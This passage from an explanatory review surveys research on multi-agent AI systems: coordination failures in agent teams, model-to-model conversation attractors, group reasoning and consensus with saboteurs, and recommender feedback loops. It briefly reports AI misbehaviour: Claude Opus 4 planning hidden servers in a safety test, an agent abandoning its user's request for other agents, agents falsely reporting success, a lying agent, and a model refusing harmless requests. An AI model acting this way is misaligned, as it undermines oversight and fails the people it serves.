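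Similarity between agents changes the risk to the whole group even if no individual agent becomes less reliable. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, and the system can cope with up to five mistakes at once. If the mistakes are independent, more than five occur in 0.3 per cent of cases. If all 30 agents always decide alike, all 30 make the mistake in 5 per cent of cases. The average number of mistakes is 1.5 either way, and testing one agent at a time would show the same 5 per cent error rate.

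Agents can also interfere with each other when each one makes a correct decision. In an account of an earlier project, Anthropic describes parallel agents that were trying to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes.

Larger coding projects require agents to build on each other's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes as pull requests, which became part of the game only when someone merged them. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, and both models merged a steeply smaller share as the team grew. Many of the requests conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

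Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, mainly because they rarely edited one another's files, so a high merge rate alone does not show cooperation. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared code. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

Working separately is a good strategy when the parts of a task are independent. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned areas alone found 21. The team used about four times as much computation, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the assigned areas. Inside those areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computation. No agent in the team relied on another's results, so when one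 missed a flaw, the others' work was not harmed.

### Classifying failed team runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures in existing agent teams. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups and is based on more than 200 records of runs, most of them from systems that write software or solve problems. Six popular systems, using GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, though they were not all given the same tests.

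| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

Three people who labelled the same records at first agreed only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After they refined the definitions together, the score rose to 0.88. A later version covers 1,642 records, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

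Counting errors in failed runs does not show which ones caused the failures, because successful runs may contain the same errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found repeated steps in 71 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones. Some repetition seems to be a normal part of searching for a solution.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a classification from 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models and compared these debates with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2 per cent also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the agents stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 60 per cent of the failed debates and only 8 per cent of the successful ones. Neither increasing the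 team from three agents to seven nor giving the agents roles significantly reduced failures. Letting them look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

The teams in MAST share a workspace and a common task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of these failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job. The same act can also be loyal to one person and fail another. In Anthropic's translation experiment, an agent abandoned its own user's request by keeping its promise to the other agents.

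### Old concurrency errors in new systems

*Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures that look like poor communication are errors that database engineers have known for decades. One is the stale read, in which an agent reads a file and writes code that uses a function in it while a second agent renames that function. Both agents do their tasks properly, but the program no longer works. Another is the lost update, in which two agents open the same file and edit different parts, and the second agent's save erases the first agent's edit.

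Language models are especially prone to such errors because they reason for seconds or minutes and then act in milliseconds, so what they have read can go out of date before they act. Yang and colleagues argue that better models cannot solve this, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows. If each pair of agents has a 1 per cent chance of colliding, ten agents (45 pairs) have a 36 per cent chance of at least one collision, and eighty agents (3,160 pairs) are practically certain to have one. The argument takes the chance per pair as given, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview lowered it by keeping to their own files.

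It is also unclear how many failures are of this kind. Yang and colleagues attribute all of MAST's failures from misalignment between agents to stale reads and inconsistent data. But this category includes agents that do not ask for clarification or that act against their own reasoning, which can happen even if only one agent works at a time. A coding system that they cite provides more direct evidence. It solved 63.3 per cent of its tasks when each agent had a separate copy of the files and 55.5 per cent when all the agents shared one copy. A single agent solved 57.2 per cent.

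Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested several remedies on ten pairs of office and server tasks, with ten trials for each pair. In one pair, the first agent must repair every service that runs a faulty version of some software. The second must set up a trial copy of one of these services. In one run, events took this order:

1. The first agent lists the faulty services.
2. The second agent reads which version the service uses and creates a copy with the same faulty version.
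3. The first agent repairs the services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the copy was still faulty. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, only 13 per cent of trials without coordination ended correctly. This is not a typical rate, because they chose tasks that would conflict. The traditional remedy is a lock, which reserves an object until the agent has finished. Several agents can hold read locks on the same object, but an agent can change it only if no other agent holds a lock on it. The agents read widely at the start, and each then needed to change something the other had locked, which caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The system resolved each deadlock by undoing one agent's work and restarting that agent. With these restarts, the pair was on average only 4 per cent faster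 than two agents working one after the other. A second traditional method lets both agents continue and makes one start again if a conflict appears. It was slower than working in sequence and used 83 per cent more tokens.

Lyu and colleagues' own method fixes an order among the agents at the start. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, the later one receives a notice, decides whether the change matters, and repairs only the affected part of its work. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, so the agents cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle, as with numbered forks. The agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when they worked one after another, and about 95 per cent as reliably.

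Another option is to let deadlocks happen and detect them. *SyncPlan* (2026) keeps a graph of which agent is waiting for which and makes a new plan whenever the graph contains a cycle.

### Robots that learn to give way

Agents can also learn to avoid deadlock. Müller used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, to train four simulated warehouse robots to reach their goals without blocking each other, and compared them with two planning programs. The robots all used the same neural network, but each could see only the cells around it, so the network could make one robot wait while another went ahead.

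The planners had the whole map and one minute to find routes. The joint planner considers the moves of all the robots together. With five possible actions per robot, there are 625 combinations per step for four robots and 390,625 for eight. The conflict-based planner finds a route for each robot separately, then changes the routes where they collide.

| Layout | Joint planner | Conflict-based planner | PPO | IMPALA |
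|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Aisles with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Diagonal aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Training gave no clear advantage in the open layout but a large one in the aisles with dead ends. The comparison somewhat favours the trained robots, because a planner fails if it needs more than a minute to find a solution, while training time does not count.

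The PPO robots, trained in groups of four, kept a high success rate in groups of up to eight but failed completely in a group of 18. In the dining philosophers experiment, adding agents made deadlock rarer, since each extra philosopher brings a fork, whereas extra robots have to share the same aisles.

The robots' learned behaviour also depended on the map they trained on. After training only in the production hall, the PPO robots succeeded in 34 per cent of cases on average across the four layouts. Adding the diagonal aisles to their training, without making it longer, raised the average to 58 per cent. Müller trained each version only once for this comparison, so the exact differences are uncertain. All the tests were in simulation.

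### Better models or better protocols

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models would not be enough to prevent the failures in MAST. Lyu and colleagues go further about the faulty copy, saying that no stronger model would have acted differently, because each step was correct when the agent took it. But the first agent's final check listed the new copy, and the agent dismissed it as outside its task. A more careful agent could have reported it. The protocol that Lyu and colleagues propose also relies on the model's judgement. In five of 100 trials, an agent received notice of a relevant change and wrongly ignored it.

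In Anthropic's translation experiment, changing the model but not the set-up changed the usual outcome from force or endless conflict to a truce. But progress was not uniform, and Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

When agents compete for something they could take turns using, a rule is the easier solution. Adding one paragraph to the prompt was enough for Gemini, and a simple rule is also easier to check than a model's judgement. However, the rule works only if every agent follows it, which a company can arrange for its own agents but not for agents run by others.

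If three users share one program and each wants it written only in their own choice of language, a better model or protocol cannot satisfy them all. Somebody has to choose one language and have the power to enforce that choice. The commentary on Anthropic's experiments suggests that this is why appointing a chief executive did not help the coding teams. The chief executive had no power to cancel work or control budgets, and no way to refer unclear instructions to a human.

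## Experiments with language models in conversation with each other

When two language models converse without a human, each model's output becomes the other's next input, and little else enters the loop. Researchers have run such conversations for dozens of turns, and many settle into a recognisable pattern. Similarly, groups of models discussing a question with a right answer often agree before any of them has used the decisive fact.

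### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained a spiral emoji 2,725 times.

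The 90 to 100 per cent figure applies to the philosophical opening. The system card gives no exact rate for the final state, which Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Claude Opus 4 also reached this state in automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, doing so within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of cases. In one test, it began by planning a network of hidden servers for an auditor that was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and ended with short Buddhist phrases.

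A common explanation is that the two copies amplify a tendency they share. In Ko and Geiping's summary (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026), each model returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. They credit the idea to Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which compares the conversations to games of Chinese whispers played with AI-made pictures, which usually end in caricature.

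The effect compounds, as the two booksellers' prices did. If each reply is 10 per cent warmer than the message it answers, warmth nearly doubles after seven replies and is 17 times its original level after thirty. Language can become only so effusive, so the growth eventually stops and the conversation stays near that limit.

Another observation in the system card fits this explanation. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase. Proving the explanation would require measuring how much each reply adds.

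### Different models, different endings

If a shared tendency drives the pattern, changing that tendency should change how the conversations end. In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same kind of test for several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations per model and 30 turns per conversation.

| Model | A typical ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
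| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview end in a livelock. One copy says goodbye, the other replies politely, and the reply seems to call for another. In one conversation, a copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word, but the two kept exchanging farewells.

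*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports on 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. A language model assigned each stage of a conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which count as bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the bliss ending disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward.

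The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 may come from differing definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count any meditative or highly compressed symbolic exchange, whereas Anthropic describes long runs of capitalised affirmations and cosmic symbols. The prompts also differed. Either way, the pattern appears in some models other than Claude, but not in all models.

### Where debates end up

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in conversations with a set subject. In each debate, two models argued about one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The two sides were copies of one model in some debates and different models in others.

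A program converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies had similar lists, and the researchers subtracted the average for each topic. The final replies of a model debating itself mark its end region. To measure how distinct this region is, they divided

the average squared distance to the final replies of the nearest other model

by

the average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre.

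The eight models in this comparison scored between 1.50 and 4.08. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score is always at least 1 because the first quantity equals the spread of both models' replies plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored below 2.

The paths and the controls provide better evidence. Debates between copies of different models started in the same region and moved apart. They still did so when both participants had the neutral role of discussant, so the pattern doesn't depend on the assigned sides. Some debates were repeated with three random seeds and ended in similar regions each time.

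When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated itself. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with a copy of itself and 1 means it goes all the way to its partner's usual end region, GPT-4.1 nano shifted by an average of 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.27. Claude Haiku pulled every partner at least slightly more than the partner pulled it. Models also moved in directions that led toward neither end region, so the outcome of a mixed debate is not simply an average of the two models' usual outcomes.

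A separate measurement of style supports the finding. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Other models, including GPT-4o mini, made their partners more flattering.

The debates also suggest that amplification does not affect every opinion, though it may explain how a shared liking for gratitude grows from reply to reply. Neutral discussants settled at a level of support typical of their model and did not become steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften the positions they had to defend, while Grok maintained a strongly supportive one.

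### Two models that repeat each other

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, studied a minimal feedback loop between Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion weights, and Llama 2, with 13 billion. Both were base models, which predict text but have no further training as assistants. Each model read only the other's latest output and continued it with up to 50 tokens. Each conversation had 25 turns, with one output from each model per turn.

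Of 50 conversations, each with a different opening sentence, 35 ended in mutual repetition. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a list of local places that the speaker likes to visit, from the grocery store to the auto parts store. After one model produced such a list, the other received only the list and extended it. Some of the other 15 conversations instead lost the subject by jumping to computer code or numerical data.

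The experiment shows that training the models separately doesn't reliably prevent the loop, because the second model continues the first one's repetitive pattern. How much the partner contributes is unclear, since models also repeat themselves when they write alone and the experiment has no comparison in which one model continues its own text.

### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study groups that agree too early. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each member knows more points for Ann than for Ben, but together they know four for Ben and three for Ann. The group chooses correctly only if its members share what the others don't know and give weight to what they hear.

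Human groups are bad at pooling information that is split among their members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that such groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only some members knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted studies of this kind for language models and added generated cases, for a total of 65 tasks. They report that the models also failed consistently.

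In 2026, Anthropic had groups of four copies of a model discuss two options and then vote, on choices such as hiring, investment and buying property. Over 400 trials per model, most copies in a group voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time with other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the reasoning was not too hard.

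If four members tossed coins, at least three would pick the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31 per cent. This is below 50 per cent because a two-to-two tie is not a majority. Most of the range for the weaker models lies below 31 per cent, so after discussion they did about as badly as coin tossing, or worse.

Telling agents to trust each other more would not solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent had to decide from the overlapping reports of four others, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy as the lies became more frequent, but Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The deciding agent in this test needs to discount a report that contradicts the others, whereas in a hidden profile the one agent that disagrees may have the decisive fact.

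### When debate helps

Pitre and colleagues analysed debates that show both the benefit and the harm of discussion. They recorded whether the majority's answer was right at the start and whether the group's answer was right at the end. A vote without discussion would have produced the starting majority's answer.

| Type of question | Majority right at the start | Group right at the end |
|---|---|---|
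| Medicine | 7% | 63% |
| Finding and combining facts (HotpotQA) | 41% | 61% |
| General knowledge | 54% | 66% |
| Financial reports | 37% | 48% |
| Ethical judgement | 71% | 62% |

Debate improved the result in every category except ethics. The medical debates relied more on evidence, though their very low starting point also left unusual room for improvement. On ethical questions, an initially correct minority of agents changed the group's answer in 2 per cent of debates and failed to in 29 per cent. Discussion seems to help most when an agent can point to something that others can check.

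The first exchange of answers matters most. In the first round, most errors were individual agents' mistakes in reasoning or framing the question. After the agents had seen each other's answers, they made fewer of these errors but more often agreed without enough support. This premature agreement occurred in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often, which may be why Pitre and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding agents.

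The agents' confidence rose during the debate even when their answers were wrong, so it was not a reliable sign that they were right. Asking each agent to commit to an answer and list its evidence before seeing the others' responses would at least preserve a record of the minority view.

### Failing to agree on a number

Agents can also fail to agree when any answer is acceptable. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50. The group had to settle on one of these numbers within 50 rounds, and no agent had a reason to prefer any of them. In each round, the agents made proposals with short explanations and voted on whether to stop.

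Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 16 per cent. Success fell from 47 per cent in groups of four to 33 per cent in groups of sixteen. Most failures were stalls or timeouts, in which the agents kept making proposals but never finished. With Qwen3-14B, merely mentioning that saboteurs might exist lowered the success rate from 75 to 59 per cent.

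A fixed rule would solve the version without saboteurs. If every agent adopts the lowest number from the first round, they all agree in the second. As with the numbered forks, the agents need a way to break the symmetry, and conversation does not reliably provide one.

The rule needs safeguards against saboteurs, because one could announce a new lowest number every round. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used an older method that discards the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. Suppose the proposals are 3, 10, 20, 21, 23, 40 and 49. Discarding two from each end leaves 20, 21 and 23, so all the agents choose their next number from a narrower range, which shrinks further each round.

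The experiment used 15 honest agents, all running a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Classical theory guarantees that some method can produce agreement with up to seven saboteurs, but without the filter the agents often failed to agree when there were only two. With the filter, they agreed almost every time. In ten trials without saboteurs, the filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent. The saboteurs always pushed toward the extremes and did not know about the filter. A cleverer saboteur could try to evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest agents' range.

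These were small models, and stronger ones may agree on a number more easily. The filter is suitable only when it doesn't matter which answer the group chooses. In a hidden-profile task, it would tend to discard the member whose information should determine the answer.

### Breaking the loop

Pairing different models is more likely to change where a conversation settles than to stop it from settling. Mistral and Llama fell into repetition together, and a weaker model can adopt the patterns of a stronger partner. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, teams made up of copies of one model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, but fewer communication problems. The researchers suggest that copies coordinate easily because they share assumptions, including wrong ones.

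An outside task probably helps more. Claude Opus 4 reached the bliss state in most open-ended conversations but in only 13 per cent of the tests with a task or role. This comparison is not controlled, because the model's partner in those tests was not simply another copy with the same freedom. Tasks that the models invent for themselves are less effective. Anthropic observed that some conversations opened with a small shared project, but this structure faded within a few turns. An outside task can keep supplying new information, such as a test result or the contents of a file, that does not come from the models' shared habits.

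A stopping rule can end a conversation between models even when no new information arrives. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes two models that assess a patient's notes separately, exchange their verdicts and reasons, and reconsider until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. One model controls the loop and tells the other whether to continue, so the two cannot end up waiting for each other. The limit on rounds does not guarantee that each call to a model finishes. The final verdict can also be wrong, for example if the models agree on a wrong answer too early and the rule ends the discussion.

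Endless pleasantries are a minor risk for agents with a clear assignment and a limit on turns. They matter more when agents stay connected after their work is done, as in the nine-day exchange between two deployed agents described in the section on single incidents. A long conversation can also affect later work. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful requests after a conversation with a copy of themselves, and most of the models that had room to improve responded more safely. The spiritual content of those conversations may not have been the cause, since a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests.

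Premature agreement is the more serious problem for working agents, because agents that divide a job often hold different information, and a confident wrong answer looks like finished work. If one agent can read all the facts, Anthropic's results support giving them to that agent rather than asking a group to discuss them. If there is too much material for one agent, or confidentiality prevents sharing it all, the group needs a procedure that makes each member report what only it knows before anyone proposes an answer.

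## Statistical studies of deployed systems

The logs of a deployed system record what people did while it was running, but rarely what they would have done without it. If a feed shows more football to someone who watches football, it may be changing that person's tastes or only responding to them, and the logs would look the same in both cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish between such explanations by changing the system for a random group of users, running programs that imitate users, and examining the records case by case.

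### Recommendations and narrowing interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a person whose interest in an item changes whenever a recommender shows it. For some items, each click raises the interest μ by a small amount δ, and each showing without a click lowers it by δ. The probability of a click is p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so the expected change per showing is

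δ·(2p − 1)

This is positive when μ is above zero and negative when it is below, so zero is an unstable fixed point. With δ = 0.01, a person who starts at μ = 1 initially clicks 73 per cent of the time and, after about 280 showings, typically clicks 95 per cent.

A more accurate recommender drives a person's interests to extremes faster, because it keeps choosing what the person already likes. In simulations of five recommenders, the one given information about which items were most self-reinforcing did this fastest, and one that chose at random did it slowest. Random exploration can also make the problem worse by helping a system find the self-reinforcing items. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items continually, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. In their model, the recommender only speeds up or slows down a process that the person's own reactions drive. People who tire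 of items they see often would behave differently.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the whole retraining loop on real consumption data. When users adopted recommendations at a fixed rate, each person's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested. The study simulated users' reactions to the recommendations rather than observing them.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment with real listeners on Spotify. A control group received podcasts that were popular in their demographic group, and a treatment group received podcasts chosen based on their own music history. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9 per cent and lowered the diversity of the average person's listening by 11.5 per cent, yet diversity across all listeners rose by 6 per cent. For example, if people switch from the same six podcasts on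 six subjects to six podcasts each on their own favourite subject, each person's listening becomes narrower but differs more from other people's. The experiment measured only one pass through the feedback loop, so it did not show whether a model trained on the narrower listening would narrow it further.

### A reminder to go to sleep

A campaign on a Chinese short-video platform offers better evidence of retraining. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a random tenth of its users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

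The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the treated group. Use was equal in both groups among people who never opened the app at night and among viewers of live streams, which the boost did not affect. A flaw in the random assignment is therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

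Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had collected little evidence that they liked it. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system retrained on it. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in the treated users' recommendations was 3.9 per cent larger than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.5 per cent larger. The shares of books and cars fell by 2.4 and 1.8 per cent.

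Alternatively, the videos may have acted as advertisements and changed what people wanted. To examine this, Luo and colleagues split the viewing of each category into two factors, how much of it the feed recommended and how much of the recommended content users played, and found that both changed. The change in recommendations fits their account, but a feed that learns from its users would also change if the users' tastes had changed first.

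Two results fit the account less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent in the weeks after the campaign, much less than games. The boost also raised the share of users who received a reminder by only 16 percentage points, so the estimates imply that a single video of under thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached. The random assignment still shows that the campaign caused the increase, and the persistence of the increase shows that the campaign had a lasting effect on the model, the users or both. The effect shrank over the eight weeks, so the loop prolonged the disturbance but did not amplify it.

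### Political recommendations

Critics of recommenders often describe a stronger loop, in which a feed detects a mild political preference, recommends something more extreme, and repeats the process. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using programs that logged in as viewers. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar.

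Across 125 viewing histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

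The sidebar loop therefore seems to need constant input from the viewer to keep going. But the researchers grouped people by all 120 videos, including the 60 they then used to compare the bots, which probably widens the gap for the heaviest viewers. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced what people chose in the real histories. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they provide little evidence about the system that first caused alarm.

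In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each video led to four recommendations, of which either two or three shared the video's political slant. The more slanted lists changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

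Participants in these three experiments watched at most five videos, so the result concerns one short session. An experiment of this size could not detect a shift in opinion of a hundredth of a standard deviation per session, but over a hundred sessions such shifts might add up to a large change. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups.

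In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They assigned the feeds at random, so some people had to switch in each direction. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who kept their old feed.

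| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off did not. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

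Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to changes in which accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them, so the activists' posts also appeared in those users' chronological feeds. Among people who began with a chronological feed, switching to the algorithm led to 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological version of their feed. Switching the algorithm off does not undo this. However, users had chosen their starting feed before the experiment, so those who began with the chronological feed may differ from those who began with the algorithmic one in ways that the researchers could not measure.

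This asymmetry affects how earlier null results should be interpreted. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election switched the algorithm off and found no effect on political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced what people saw from sources sharing their politics. Removing an influence after years of exposure tests whether its effects can be reversed, so a null result may mean that the effects last. Still, none of these studies observed the steadily more extreme opinions that the stronger loop would produce.

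### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, including those by bots, the approved programs that do routine maintenance. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Pairs of bots reverted each other more evenly than pairs of humans did. The bots' reverts typically came about a month apart and sometimes continued for years. The paper described these exchanges as sterile "fights", which would make them livelocks.

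The figure of 105 reverts per bot is a poor measure of how prone the bots were to conflict, because bots edit far more than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues note this, and found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, studied 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in the articles of seven Wikipedia language editions up to 2016. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was more than 62 days old.

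One supposed fight concerned a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States:

1. In February 2009, an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash in its title. The forwarding page now led to the old title, which in turn led to the new one.
2. A bot called Xqbot removed the detour by pointing the page straight at the new title.
3. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces again, which created a new detour.
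4. A second bot, DarknessBot, repaired it, and so restored the page to its state before Xqbot's edit.

The database records step 4 as one bot undoing another's work, although both bots ran the same code for the same purpose. The only disagreement was between humans, about a dash. Most of the reverts in the English edition had similarly ordinary causes.

| Reason for the revert, English articles | Share |
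|---|---|
| Repairing forwarding pages | 45.2% |
| Updating links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Other routine maintenance | 2.6% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% |
| Unclassified, or marked only as a revert | 1.5% |

The two teams disagree partly because they counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues seem to have followed each pair of bots across all pages, whereas Geiger and Halfaker checked whether the pair kept reverting each other on the same page. Suppose one bot's repairs undo the other's on 500 pages, and the reverse happens on 500 different pages. The first method would show a long, evenly matched conflict, even though no page changed back and forth.

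Some bots did come into real conflict. One bot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form, which another bot shortened every month or two. They reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016, a bug made one bot delete parts of references that another kept restoring, and the two made 396 reverts on 15 pages. Both conflicts ended when a person changed the code.

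Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 per cent of the reverts, and at most 4 per cent, were real conflicts. The lower figure excludes exchanges slower than 180 days. Their classification relies mainly on the comments that bots attach to their edits, which can be wrong. For example, the faulty bot of 2016 labelled its deletions as rescued sources. Both researchers were experienced Wikipedians, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they knew how to interpret the records but also had some stake in the answer. They published examples and code so that others could check their work.

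### Prices set by software

Pricing programs that react to one another, like those of the two booksellers, form an interaction loop. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied such loops among German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper. German stations must report price changes to a public authority, so there is a detailed record of them. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no register lists which stations used it, so the researchers looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

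Stations might have adopted the software because their local market was already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did.

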